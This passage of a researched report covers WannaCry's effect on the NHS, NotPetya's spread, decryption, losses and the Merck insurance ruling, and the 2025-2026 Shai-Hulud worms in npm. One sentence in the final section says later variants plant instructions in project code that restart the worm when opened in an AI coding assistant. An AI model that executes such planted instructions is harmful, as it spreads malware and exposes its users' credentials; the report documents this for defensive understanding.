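Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths, but they counted only deaths in A&E departments, which are rare (about 0.3 per trust per day). They estimated zero difference between infected and other trusts, with a margin of error of about 0.1 deaths per trust per day either way. Across the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, that margin equals about 18 deaths over the week, compared with a normal total of about 53. They could therefore have missed a rise of a third in A&E deaths.

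The study could not detect deaths on the wards, at home or months later from a cancer diagnosed late. If a patient in a diverted ambulance died in A&E, the death counted towards the receiving hospital's total. The hospital records also do not measure complications or pain, and Ghafur and colleagues note that they may be incomplete for that week. They add that staff whose computers were down could not have reported safety incidents in the usual way.

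A later study did find an association between WannaCry and deaths. In *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* (2023), Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues studied whether hospitals did better when they could see GP records, and adjusted for WannaCry among other factors. In 2017, trusts that the worm had affected scored about 7.3 points higher on a standardised index of hospital mortality (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1).

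The index sets the expected number of deaths at 100, so 7.3 extra points over a year equal nearly four weeks of normal deaths. One week of disruption is unlikely to have caused that many. The affected trusts probably differed from the rest in a way the study did not adjust for, although care delayed in May could have contributed to some later deaths. Comparing the same trusts' mortality before the attack would help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues thought the association deserved further investigation.

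A longer attack on one hospital trust can also do more harm than WannaCry did to the average trust it infected. In October 2016, ordinary ransomware called Globe2, which was not a worm, hit the Northern Lincolnshire and Goole trust, which WannaCry later infected too. The disruption lasted four days. The trust cancelled 2,800 appointments and transferred women with high-risk labours to other hospitals. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that WannaCry caused about 400 extra outpatient cancellations at the average infected trust, a seventh as many.

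### Why the harm stayed limited

The kill switch limited the number of machines that WannaCry encrypted, and the national patient database and email service escaped infection. The timing also helped, because most GP practices close at weekends and technicians had two days to work on their computers after the Friday attack. By Sunday evening 3,486 practices, or 44 per cent, had installed the necessary patches. Slammer had also begun on a Friday night in the United States, when most offices were empty. But NHS England had no on-call arrangements for its computer staff, so the weekend response to WannaCry depended on staff volunteering to work.

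Many services kept going on paper, as the 911 dispatchers had in 2003. Hospital staff could write notes and give out medicines without a computer, though more slowly. Paper was much less useful for scans and laboratory tests. Some hospitals could still scan a patient but could not send the images to the doctor treating the patient elsewhere.

Spare capacity at nearby hospitals probably mattered most for emergencies. Twenty of the 25 infected acute trusts kept treating urgent patients all weekend, and other hospitals took the patients the remaining five could not treat. Ghafur and colleagues calculated that if WannaCry had infected every trust, A&E departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer patients that week, and the lost activity would have been worth £35 million. This estimate scales up what happened at the infected trusts, whose patients could go to other hospitals. It probably understates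 the harm, because if every hospital had been infected, patients who were turned away might have had nowhere to go.

The analog display at Davis-Besse was a dependable backup because it shared no software with the system it replaced. A neighbouring hospital is a much less dependable backup if it runs the same operating system and lacks the same patch. This was a real possibility in the NHS, where more than 90 per cent of devices ran Windows 7.

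### What the NHS changed

Trusts could have kept WannaCry out by following advice they already had. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had told them on 17 March and 28 April to install the patch. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them act. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyber attack but had not tested it locally. Two reviews had warned the department about the danger in July 2016, but it did not publish a formal response until July 2017, two months after the outbreak.

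Until the day of the attack, no national body had checked whether trusts acted on security alerts. That day, NHS England told trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or repaired the damage. NHS Digital later built an online system to collect these confirmations. National bodies also wrote to every trust, asking its board to ensure that the trust had acted on all 39 alerts issued between March and May and had secured its firewalls. They planned to move £21 million from existing technology budgets to improve security at major trauma centres. The department gave local organisations until April 2018 to replace unsupported software or manage its risks. When WannaCry struck, about 5 per cent of NHS computers and equipment were still running Windows XP, which was unsupported.

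The evidence that these reforms were carried out is mixed. The online system was in place when the National Audit Office reported, and it filled a serious gap. Most of the other measures were still requests or plans, and its investigation covered events only up to 30 September 2017, before the deadline for unsupported software. In 2019 Ghafur and colleagues described a considerable increase in capital spending on NHS security and money for Windows 10 upgrades, but they thought ordinary technology budgets also had to grow to keep systems secure. Repeating the inspections that all 88 trusts had failed would be a better test of how well a trust would withstand another worm, which spending figures do not measure.

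## NotPetya, 2017: what was rebuilt and what was lost for good

On 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry, malware called NotPetya began to spread from Ukraine, and it reached at least 64 countries. It encrypted each computer's disk and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but it was really a wiper, because it had no way to restore the data. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes it as an attack by Russian military intelligence on Ukraine's banks, firms and government. It also hit Russia's largest oil producer, a Danish shipping line and an American drug company. The name distinguishes it from Petya, a 2016 ransomware program it resembled.

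### Entry through an accounting update

Companies in Ukraine used a program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. ESET (2017), a security firm, found a back door in three of the 14 updates that M.E.Doc's users received between 14 April and 22 June. ESET thought it very unlikely that the attackers could have built it without the program's source code.

The back door collected email passwords and the number that identifies each legal entity in Ukraine. It hid this information in M.E.Doc's ordinary requests to its update server, and the server's replies could carry a program for the machine to run. One of the back door's commands matched the way NotPetya started on its first victims.

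The attackers had apparently tried to spread different ransomware through the M.E.Doc back door in May, with little success. M.E.Doc's makers had released an update without the back door the day before, and ESET guesses that most users had installed it, unknowingly removing the back door.

The drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that automatically checked for M.E.Doc updates, and it received the malware through one of them. Automatic updating seems to have protected many machines from Conficker, and NotPetya is a poor reason to stop it. But the attack shows that an updater is only as safe as the supplier's server, which the customer cannot inspect.

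Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, thought his company was probably collateral damage, according to SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack*. He may be right, but the attackers could have used the identification numbers to learn whose networks they were in, so they either did not check or did not mind.

### Why patched machines fell

Microsoft (2017) explained on the day of the outbreak that NotPetya needed only one infected machine to affect a whole network. It ran a tool that extracted passwords from the machine's memory, and it could take over logged-in users' sessions. It then copied itself to other computers through ordinary file sharing and started the copies with legitimate administration tools. According to a later Microsoft analysis, NotPetya tried exploits only if these methods failed on a machine. It then used either EternalBlue, which WannaCry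 had used, or a related exploit called EternalRomance.

Microsoft's March patch blocked both exploits, but a program that logs in with a valid password does not need an exploit, as the Morris worm had shown. Crosignani and colleagues point out that NotPetya could infect one unpatched computer and use the passwords it found there to infect patched ones. In a firm that had patched 990 of its 1,000 Windows machines, WannaCry could infect only the other ten, while NotPetya could infect all 1,000 if an administrator with access to every machine had recently logged in to one of those ten.

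The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's ruling in an insurance case, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), gives unusually exact timings for NotPetya's spread. The worm infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and over 40,000 in the end. If it started from one machine, the number doubled about every seven seconds at first, which is close to Slammer's rate on the open internet. The increase from 10,000 to 20,000 took up to three and a half minutes, whereas a logistic curve with a ceiling of 40,000 would have taken about ten seconds. NotPetya probably spread through the well-connected parts of the network almost at once and took longer to reach the others. Nobody at Merck could have intervened before it had infected thousands of computers.

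### Why payment was useless

A ransomware gang that means to sell keys needs a way to match each key to its victim. NotPetya displayed an installation ID that seemed to do this, but Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reported that the ID was random data, so the attackers could not have derived a key from it. Suiche, in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, independently reached the same conclusion and thought the ransom demand was a lure for the media.

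Victims had to contact the attackers by email, and Kaspersky noted reports that somebody had already shut the account down. By then the attackers had received 24 payments, worth just under $6,000. The files could not be recovered even by paying, so the closure probably saved some victims the $300 ransom, although people worried at the time that it would prevent victims from getting their files back.

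### What researchers could decrypt

ESET thought the attackers had done all they could to make decryption unlikely. They had also copied a serious mistake from the original Petya.

NotPetya encrypted a computer in two stages. While Windows was still running, it encrypted files of certain types. After a restart, code that ran in place of Windows encrypted the master file table, which is the disk's index of where every file is, and the first 1,024 bytes of the files themselves. This second stage used a cipher called Salsa20, which generates a long stream of key bytes and combines each one with a byte of data:

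*c* = *p* ⊕ *k*

Here *p* is the original byte, *k* the key byte and *c* the encrypted byte. The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 1 where the two inputs differ and 0 where they agree. The operation reverses itself, so *k* = *c* ⊕ *p*. Anyone who knows the original byte can therefore calculate the key byte that encrypted it. This is harmless as long as the cipher never reuses a key byte.

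CrowdStrike's *Decrypting NotPetya/Petya* explains how NotPetya reused parts of its key stream. A disk stores data in sectors of 512 bytes, so the code should have moved 512 bytes along the key stream for each new sector, but it moved only one. Neighbouring sectors therefore shared 511 of their 512 key bytes, and a researcher who worked out part of the stream could use it in many other places.

The file table was a good starting point because almost every entry begins with the same eight bytes. CrowdStrike recovered 27,975 of 27,984 entries on a test machine and published its tool, which took two to 30 minutes per disk.

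The files were harder because their contents vary. Shared software, usually a weakness in the history of worms, helped with the repair. CrowdStrike's *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* describes how researchers used the recovered table to find standard Windows files on the encrypted disk. They compared these with clean copies from a collection of almost 340,000 to obtain more of the key stream, which they then used on the owner's own files.

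CrowdStrike's method recovered 995 of 1,000 test files. It also worked on almost all the encrypted files on most of the few real disks the company examined, although the researchers had no originals to compare them with. The method attacks only the second stage of encryption, so a document that NotPetya had already encrypted in the first stage would presumably still be unreadable. The full tool often needed manual guidance, so CrowdStrike did not release it and invited victims to get in touch instead. Owners also had to have kept the disk, and reinstalling Windows on it might have overwritten the data the researchers needed.

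### Maersk's first ten days

Maersk carries about a fifth of the world's shipping containers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025) reports a conference talk about the attack by Adam Banks, the company's former security chief. The operations centre in Britain noticed that some offices were not starting work and that people in others were suddenly logging off. Banks ordered staff to shut down the whole network, which took six to eight hours. Of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked. If NotPetya spread through Maersk as fast as it did through Merck, the shutdown came much too late to save most of the machines.

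Snabe gave Maersk's public account at the World Economic Forum in January 2018, and iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* reports that the company had no working IT for ten days. A ship carrying 10,000 to 20,000 containers reached a port every 15 minutes on average, or about 960 arrivals in that time. Snabe said staff handled 80 per cent of the normal volume manually. At terminals in New York and New Jersey, the phones and gates also failed, so workers used paper.

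Supply Chain Dive gives a much smaller figure, a 2.5 per cent decline in volumes at Maersk Line, the container business. Both figures can be right if the smaller one covers a whole quarter, because losing a fifth of the traffic for ten days would cut a three-month total by about 2.2 per cent. Snabe credited "human resilience", but did not expect it to be enough once every document was digital and ships steered themselves.

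### The surviving domain controller

To rebuild its Windows network as it had been, Maersk needed a domain controller, a server that holds the network's accounts and permissions. A large company has many of these, and they copy updates from one another. This protects the data if one server fails, but NotPetya disabled every one it could reach.

One server had been offline. Banks said a 48-hour power cut in Lagos, Nigeria, had switched it off before the attack. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected the administrator and the drive. SmarterMSP, summarizing the journalist Andy Greenberg's 2018 account, puts the surviving copy in Ghana. Banks led the recovery but was speaking from memory years later, while Greenberg wrote much closer to the event but relied on what others told him. Snabe does not mention the server in his statement as reported by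 iTnews and SecurityWeek.

The two versions differ on the location, but both include the power cut, which matters more. Maersk had not arranged to keep a copy out of the worm's reach, and Banks thought the lucky power cut saved as much as four weeks.

Maersk's recovery was only partly luck. NotPetya ran only on Windows, so it did not infect the company's Linux machines, mainframes or main storage network, and Maersk could restore data from backups. Advocates of software diversity had predicted this kind of benefit, though Maersk had probably not chosen its systems for that reason. However, the index of the backups' contents was on an infected server.

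### Rebuilding instead of decrypting

Banks had asked Microsoft for help on the first day, and he said Microsoft broke the encryption. But technicians would have had to decrypt each device separately, and Maersk had 65,000 user devices and 16,500 servers. At two hours each, the user devices alone would have taken 130,000 hours of work, and the company would still have had to remove the malware from every machine.

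Reinstalling also meant visiting each machine, but it took much less skill. Maersk prepared one clean version of Windows and its programs, and trained sales and support staff to install it, which freed the technologists for other work. The company planned to send it out on USB sticks but found that no shop had enough, so the offices of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte downloaded it and made the sticks locally. By Banks's estimate, rebuilding saved eight to ten days compared with waiting for the antivirus companies.

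Snabe said that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he would normally have expected to take six months. Most later accounts repeat these figures, and all of them rely on the same panel discussion. Deloitte, which worked on the recovery, gives a longer timetable.

| What Maersk had back | Time after the attack | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
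| Its most automated port terminal | 9 days | Deloitte |
| 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications | 10 days | Maersk's chairman |
| Core systems, including more than 60,000 laptops | 5 weeks | Deloitte |
| The whole business | 3 months | Adam Banks |

Deloitte also says its team checked the security of all new servers and finished just over 1,200 in ten days. At that pace 4,000 servers would take 33 days, which fits the five weeks much better than Snabe's ten days. His figure is probably the time Maersk took to get its essential systems running, with the full count of machines attached to it later.

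Few companies could have copied Maersk's recovery. Adam Banks, its technology chief, said that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his own staff of 2,000. Deloitte puts its team at just over 130, so either IBM sent nearly all of the rest or the 10,000 is too high. If every large victim had needed that much help at once, there would not have been enough people. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Banks that he had already had a similar call that day.

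### What the victims lost

Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses of eight listed companies from their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and from press reports.

| Victim | Reported cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million in 2017 | lost sales, manufacturing costs and repairs |
| FedEx, through TNT Express | $400 million | lost revenue and the restoration of systems |
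| Maersk | $300 million | lost revenue, restoration and other exceptional costs |
| Mondelez | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and restoration, the rest for lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance, Beiersdorf and WPP | $267 million together | mostly lost or delayed sales, and repairs |
| Firms and public bodies in Ukraine | not included | the researchers left out Ukrainian firms, and government agencies and hospitals everywhere |

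Some of these losses were only delays. Beiersdorf, which makes skin care products, said that €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next. Other losses may have been larger than the table shows. Merck later put its damages at about $1.4 billion, according to Carrier Management. Maersk's cost was $700 million before any lost revenue, according to Banks, more than twice the figure Snabe had announced, which included lost revenue. The official figure seems more reliable because Maersk gave it to investors at the time. Banks's figure may include improvements the company made while rebuilding.

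Financial losses are also a poor measure of what was lost permanently. The clearest sign of permanent data loss comes from FedEx. SecurityWeek reported that the company might never recover some of the data NotPetya had encrypted at TNT, its European delivery business, and iTnews reported that TNT expected some of the damage to be permanent. Six weeks after the attack, TNT's staff were still doing much of their work by hand, and customers were waiting for invoices. FedEx's warning does not show how much data it eventually lost, or whose, but the company disclosed more than most victims did, probably because US securities law requires listed companies to report serious risks to investors.

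After NotPetya, Merck could not fill some vaccine orders, including orders for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Merck reported borrowing doses of Gardasil 9, its vaccine against human papillomavirus, from a stockpile that the CDC keeps for children. The stockpile helped cover the shortfall, much as neighbouring hospitals had taken in the NHS's emergency patients. Merck had to replace the doses, and until it did, the country had fewer in reserve for an outbreak or another failure at the factory.

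The court in Merck's case noted that there was no evidence of injury or death, but the case concerned property insurance, so nobody involved had much reason to look for any. NotPetya also disrupted Nuance's dictation and transcription service, which hospitals relied on.

The biggest gap in the evidence is in Ukraine, which NotPetya hit hardest. A Ukrainian family firm that lost its accounting records did not have to report the loss to US securities regulators. The best-documented losses are therefore those of large foreign companies, which may not have been the intended target and had far more money to spend on recovery.

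### The $10 billion total

Most accounts put the worldwide damage at $10 billion. *NotPetya Malware Attack* (Shields, 2022), a student paper that draws on Greenberg's account, attributes the figure to the White House, as many others do. In its public statement of February 2018 blaming Russia for the attack, the White House put the damage only at billions of dollars and gave no breakdown, which makes the official estimate hard to check.

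The losses in the table add up to $1.8 billion, or about $2.9 billion with the higher figures for Merck and Maersk. For the total to reach $10 billion, the remaining $7 billion or so would have to come from Ukraine and from companies that published no loss figures. Banks said that NotPetya hit 7,000 companies, so an average loss of $1 million would make up the difference. A total of $10 billion is therefore plausible, but $5 billion would be just as easy to defend.

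### Losses passed to customers

A company that depended on Maersk or Merck could lose money even if none of its own computers were infected. Crosignani and colleagues used a commercial database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies, then compared each with similar firms that had no such connection. In their example, two American makers of medical equipment are alike except that one ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, which was not infected. If their profits moved together until 2017 and then diverged, NotPetya is the likely reason.

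This is a good design because the customers had no control over their exposure. Bad management may make a company more likely to catch a worm, but that doesn't mean its customers are badly managed too. The researchers also found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the attack.

Customers' operating profits fell by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their assets, relative to the comparison firms. The typical firm earned about 5 per cent, so this is a drop of roughly a quarter. Nearly all of it fell on customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, and those with five or more had no measurable loss. The customers spent their cash reserves and drew on bank credit, for which the banks charged them more, but did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had found 13 to 15 per cent more new suppliers than the comparison firms. By 2018 they were also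 more likely to have dropped the supplier that had failed them, so Maersk and the other affected suppliers lost some customers for good even though they could reinstall their software.

The researchers found no significant effect on suppliers. But their estimate is a fall of 0.5 percentage points with a standard error of 0.4, so suppliers could have suffered almost as much as customers.

The study is best known for its claim that customers of the companies NotPetya hit directly lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies themselves. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) repeat the four-fold figure in the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, but it looks much less reliable than the rest of the study. The 2020 paper's summary statistics imply about 215 affected customers with combined operating profits of around $560 billion a year, and 1.3 per cent of that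 is $7.3 billion. But the study estimated that profits fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to assets, and these firms had assets of about $9.1 trillion. Taken literally, that estimate implies a loss of $118 billion a year.

A loss of $118 billion is not believable for a few weeks of trouble at eight suppliers. The regression gives small firms the same weight as large ones, and small firms probably lost a much larger share of their assets. If this reconstruction is right, however, the $7.3 billion figure comes from treating percentage points as a percentage, and is not really a conservative version of the study's own result. An error in the dollar figure would change the four-fold multiplier, but not the evidence that customers lost money and that those with few alternatives lost most. The multiplier would also fall below three if Merck's loss was $1.4 billion.

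### Who paid

Merck had 26 property insurance policies with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies covered "all risks" except those they excluded, and they expressly included the destruction or corruption of data. Most of the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya.

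Merck sued its insurers in August 2018. Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023) reports that Merck settled with many of them, leaving eight that accounted for $699 million of the cover, just under 40 per cent.

The insurers argued that "hostile" covers any government act that reflects ill will or a wish to do harm. Their position has some merit. In an earlier case about the herbicide Agent Orange, the same court had explained that war exclusions exist because nobody can estimate the risks of war well enough to set a premium. An attack that disables thousands of companies in one day poses a similar problem, since an insurer relies on its customers not all claiming at once.

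The appeal court nevertheless ruled for Merck in May 2023, as the trial court had in December 2021. New Jersey law requires courts to read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the customer's favour. The appeal judges held that the wording required military action, and that an attack on a firm supplying accounting software to ordinary businesses did not qualify, whoever was behind it. They knew of no case in which a court had applied such an exclusion outside a war or a concerted military operation. The trial judge had added that insurers knew about state cyberattacks and had not changed their wording. This seems a sound reading of the contract, but it does not address the insurers' economic point.

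K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) calls the ruling for Merck the first appellate decision on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before New Jersey's highest court had heard the case, so the ruling did not become a final precedent. Mondelez settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022. The terms of both settlements are private, so it is not known how much of either company's loss its insurers covered. The customers in the supply-chain study had no claim under these policies.

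Insurers could avoid the same result by changing the wording of their policies, and the K&L Gates article, reprinted by JD Supra, warned companies to expect this. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had already told its insurers in August 2022 that, from the end of March 2023, their specialised cyber policies had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. NotPetya might well have met that test in Ukraine. Whether such a clause would also have excluded Merck's losses elsewhere would depend on its exact terms and on proof that a state was responsible. Merck and its insurers disagreed about Russia's role, and the trial court never had to decide it.

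## Worms in software package registries, 2025 to 2026

The attackers behind NotPetya reached their first victims by taking over one supplier's update server. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm, the largest package registry for JavaScript, and turned every victim who published software into another source of infection. A package registry is a public store from which developers download reusable software. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that also hosts source code, runs npm.

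To release a package, a developer typically logs in to npm with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how the Shai-Hulud worm searched infected machines for credentials, logged in to npm as the developer, added its code to other packages and published them. It also took credentials for GitHub and the main cloud services. According to Microsoft, a 2026 variant downloads the latest version of every package the stolen token can publish, inserts itself, raises the version number slightly and publishes the result, which looks like a routine update. Packages could run a script during installation, so the worm usually started before the developer used the package.

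### Spreading without scanning

Unlike Code Red and Slammer, Shai-Hulud sends no probes, so a network telescope would not detect it, and it needs no flaw in the victim's machine. People and automatic build systems download it themselves because they trust the package that carries it. Many people have never heard of that package and receive it because software they chose depends on it. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) gives the example of keyv, a storage package that many projects received through ESLint, a common tool for checking code.

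A registry can limit such a worm by removing infected packages quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each stolen token can publish *m* packages, and each infected package reaches a machine with a new publishing token *r* times an hour. If the registry removes infected packages after *L* hours, each stolen token leads to *mrL* more. As with a worm that destroys its hosts, the outbreak grows only if this number is above 1. With ten packages per token and one new token per package every 20 hours, the registry would have to remove packages within two hours to stop the outbreak growing. These numbers are invented, and real packages range from a few users to millions. The registry controls *L*, whereas no single organisation controls an equivalent for a scanning worm.

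### A year of outbreaks

| Start | Packages affected | Number of packages | Infected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | tinycolor, then many others | 195 | over 500 |
| 24 November 2025 | packages from Zapier, PostHog, Postman and others | hundreds | unclear |
| 11 May 2026 | TanStack, tools for building websites | 42 | 84 |
| 19 May 2026 | AntV, tools for drawing charts | 323 | 639 |
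| 4 August 2026 | keyv, cacheable and others (ChainDrop) | 444 | 2,212 |
| 7 September 2026 | four packages carrying the AntV payload | 4 | 4 |

The September 2025 figures come from SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) gives a similar count of over 180 packages. CISA and GitHub both reported more than 500 packages, but they were probably counting versions.

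BeyondMachines lists the projects in the November wave. *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (Berrueta, 2026) cites Microsoft's sightings of files from that wave between 24 November and 1 December.

The campaign resumed in April 2026 with packages related to the software company SAP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The TanStack attack followed in May, and the project published its own account the same day, available as traeai's *Postmortem*. TanStack used trusted publishing, which lets a project's automatic release system publish to npm with a short-lived credential for each release. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic test ran it before anyone had approved it. The test left tampered files in storage that the release system also used. About eight hours later, the release system loaded them, and the attacker's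 code took the short-lived credential from memory and published the infected versions without stealing an npm token. An outside researcher reported the attack within about half an hour. TanStack's maintainers thought they had been lucky, because the attacker's code made their tests fail, which drew attention to it.

The AntV count comes from the security firm Socket, as reported in DevOps Daily's *AntV npm Compromise* (2026). SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* counts 637 versions of 317 packages, all published from one account in 22 minutes. The wave's size therefore mostly reflects how many packages one account had permission to publish, not how far the worm had spread between developers.

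ChainDrop is better evidence of self-spreading because it reached more than a dozen organisations. The table's count of infected packages comes from StepSecurity, which named ChainDrop and made the count less than four hours into the outbreak. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gave a lower figure of over 1,300 versions, which may have come from an earlier count. Integrity360 gives the highest figure, 2,251 versions of 452 packages.

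Marinho writes that ChainDrop began with roughly ten packages. Growth from 10 to 444 packages in four hours means the number doubled about every 44 minutes, a little slower than the published figure of 37 minutes for Code Red. The comparison is rough because a single stolen token can add dozens of packages at once.

None of these figures is a count of infected machines. Developers download keyv over 150 million times a week, or about 3.6 million times in an average four hours. Those downloads include every version, and many projects specify an exact older one. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, says only that the attackers potentially exposed machines at a large number of organisations.

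### What removal could and could not undo

npm can remove an infected package for everyone at once, which nobody could do with Slammer. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says that in September 2025 the company removed the compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. It claims that the worm could otherwise have enabled "an endless stream of attacks". GitHub was describing its own work, but the claim is plausible because the worm could spread between developers only through npm packages.

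Removal can still be slow. TanStack's maintainers could not delete most of the infected versions themselves because npm blocks deletion of packages that others depend on. They could only mark the versions as unsafe and ask npm's staff to remove them. They said that relying on the staff adds hours during which people can still install the worm.

Copies also survive outside the registry. CISA told organisations to search their own stores of downloaded packages. Later variants added instructions to projects' source code that restart the worm when somebody opens the project in a code editor or AI coding assistant. Marinho points out that this could infect the computer of a security engineer who downloaded the project to investigate the attack.

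Removing a package does nothing about the secrets the worm has already stolen. The first version uploaded them to public GitHub repositories, where anyone could have copied them. ChainDrop encrypted most of what it took, but Microsoft found that in some cases it published a GitHub token in a form anyone could decode. The owner of a stolen token can cancel and replace it, which makes the stolen copy useless, but cannot retrieve anything the thief has already used it to copy.

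The TanStack attack hit Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the malware ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first infected packages appeared. Staff replaced the credentials they thought it had exposed but missed one. About 66 hours later, an intruder used that credential to start copying all of the company's source code, then demanded a ransom for not publishing it. Grafana Labs refused to pay.

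Grafana Labs had replaced or suspended the last of the exposed credentials by the end of 17 May. It froze all non-critical changes to its software the next day and began lifting the freeze on 26 May. Outside investigators finished on 18 June and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code its users receive. Customers' systems were never affected and the company still has all its data, but somebody else now has copies of its private code and of some business contacts' names and email addresses.

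### Two traps in the clean-up

The usual response to a stolen token is to cancel it at once, and CISA advised developers in September 2025 to replace all their credentials immediately. A variant from May 2026 made this dangerous because, according to Borecraft (2026), it keeps checking whether the stolen GitHub token still works and erases the user's files if it does not.

ChainDrop included a similar trap. According to Marinho, the trap checks the token every minute and, when the token fails, runs instructions that the attacker can change at any time, so nobody can know in advance whether it will erase files, reinstall the worm or do nothing. Microsoft describes the instructions as destructive but says that the worm tries to install the trap only in some circumstances. Neither Marinho nor Microsoft names anyone who lost files this way.

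Marinho advises disconnecting the infected machine from the network first, then saving evidence, removing the worm and only then cancelling the tokens. Disconnecting is safe because the trap waits for GitHub to reject the token, and an offline machine receives no answer. It also stops the worm from sending out more secrets. But it does not stop a thief from using the stolen tokens elsewhere, as happened at Grafana Labs, so a slow clean-up is risky too. To save time, a firm could in principle cancel the tokens from a clean machine once every infected one was offline, but this would be safe only if the firm was sure it had found every infected machine.

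The owner may not control when a token is cancelled. In March 2026 GitHub expanded a service through which people who find leaked tokens can have them cancelled, so someone else's report could trigger the malware to erase files. On 19 May npm cancelled every publishing token that could bypass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. The May variant watched GitHub tokens. If it had watched those npm tokens instead, npm's cancellation could have erased files on many infected machines at once. A backup that the infected machine cannot reach protects the files no matter who cancels the token.

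The software that firms restore can also reinfect them. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases handled by Sygnia, a firm that helps organisations respond to attacks. One victim had published infected packages to its customers and also used them in its own systems, so bringing a rebuilt machine back online could restart the infection. By contrast, owners who reinstalled Windows from the original disc after Blaster lost the patch, but the disc did not contain the worm.

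A clean restoration therefore needs package versions from before the outbreak. In September 2025 CISA recommended known safe versions released before 16 September. The release date alone did not guarantee that a version was clean, because GitHub had learned of the worm on the 14th. A valid certificate of origin does not guarantee this either. Marinho notes that the first infected version of keyv had one, because the project's official build system built it from source code that already contained the worm.

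Microsoft and Sygnia both recommend rebuilding infected build systems from trusted sources instead of just deleting the malicious package. New credentials should go only onto clean machines, since the worm could steal them from an infected one. Sygnia also warns that creating a new credential does not always cancel the old one. A firm may have thousands of credentials to replace, and without a central record, two teams can replace the same one while both miss another.

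### The registry's reforms

GitHub announced in September 2025 that it would limit publishing to three methods: manual publishing with two-factor authentication, tokens that expire after seven days, and trusted publishing. It set 19 November as the deadline for replacing tokens of the oldest type, after which it would cancel them (*npm security update*, 2025). But it cancelled them on 9 December (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025), and the second wave of the worm began between the two dates. It is unclear whether keeping to the deadline would have prevented the second wave, because the worm could also use newer tokens.

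The rules for newer tokens were also looser than the September plan. These tokens could last 90 days, and developers could let them bypass two-factor authentication for automatic releases. GitHub had reason to move slowly. Socket called the removal of the old tokens one of the most disruptive changes to npm in recent memory, and the emergency cancellation in May 2026 broke some projects' automatic releases. But in August, ChainDrop was still looking for tokens that could bypass two-factor authentication.

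Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token, but the TanStack attack showed that an attacker already inside the build system needs only a credential that lasts minutes. In June, GitHub changed the default settings that had let unapproved code run in the build system and tamper with shared storage.

GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced what looks like the most useful reform, staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A worm with a stolen token can then submit an infected package but cannot release it by itself. If every project used staged publishing, Shai-Hulud could not spread from one developer to the next without a person's help at each step. But it is optional, and a maintainer used to approving routine updates might approve an infected one.

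Other changes protect people who install packages. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that version 12 of npm's software, released on 8 July, no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them. ChainDrop spread through those scripts four weeks later. The new default could protect only people who had upgraded, and it did not block the instructions hidden in projects' source code.

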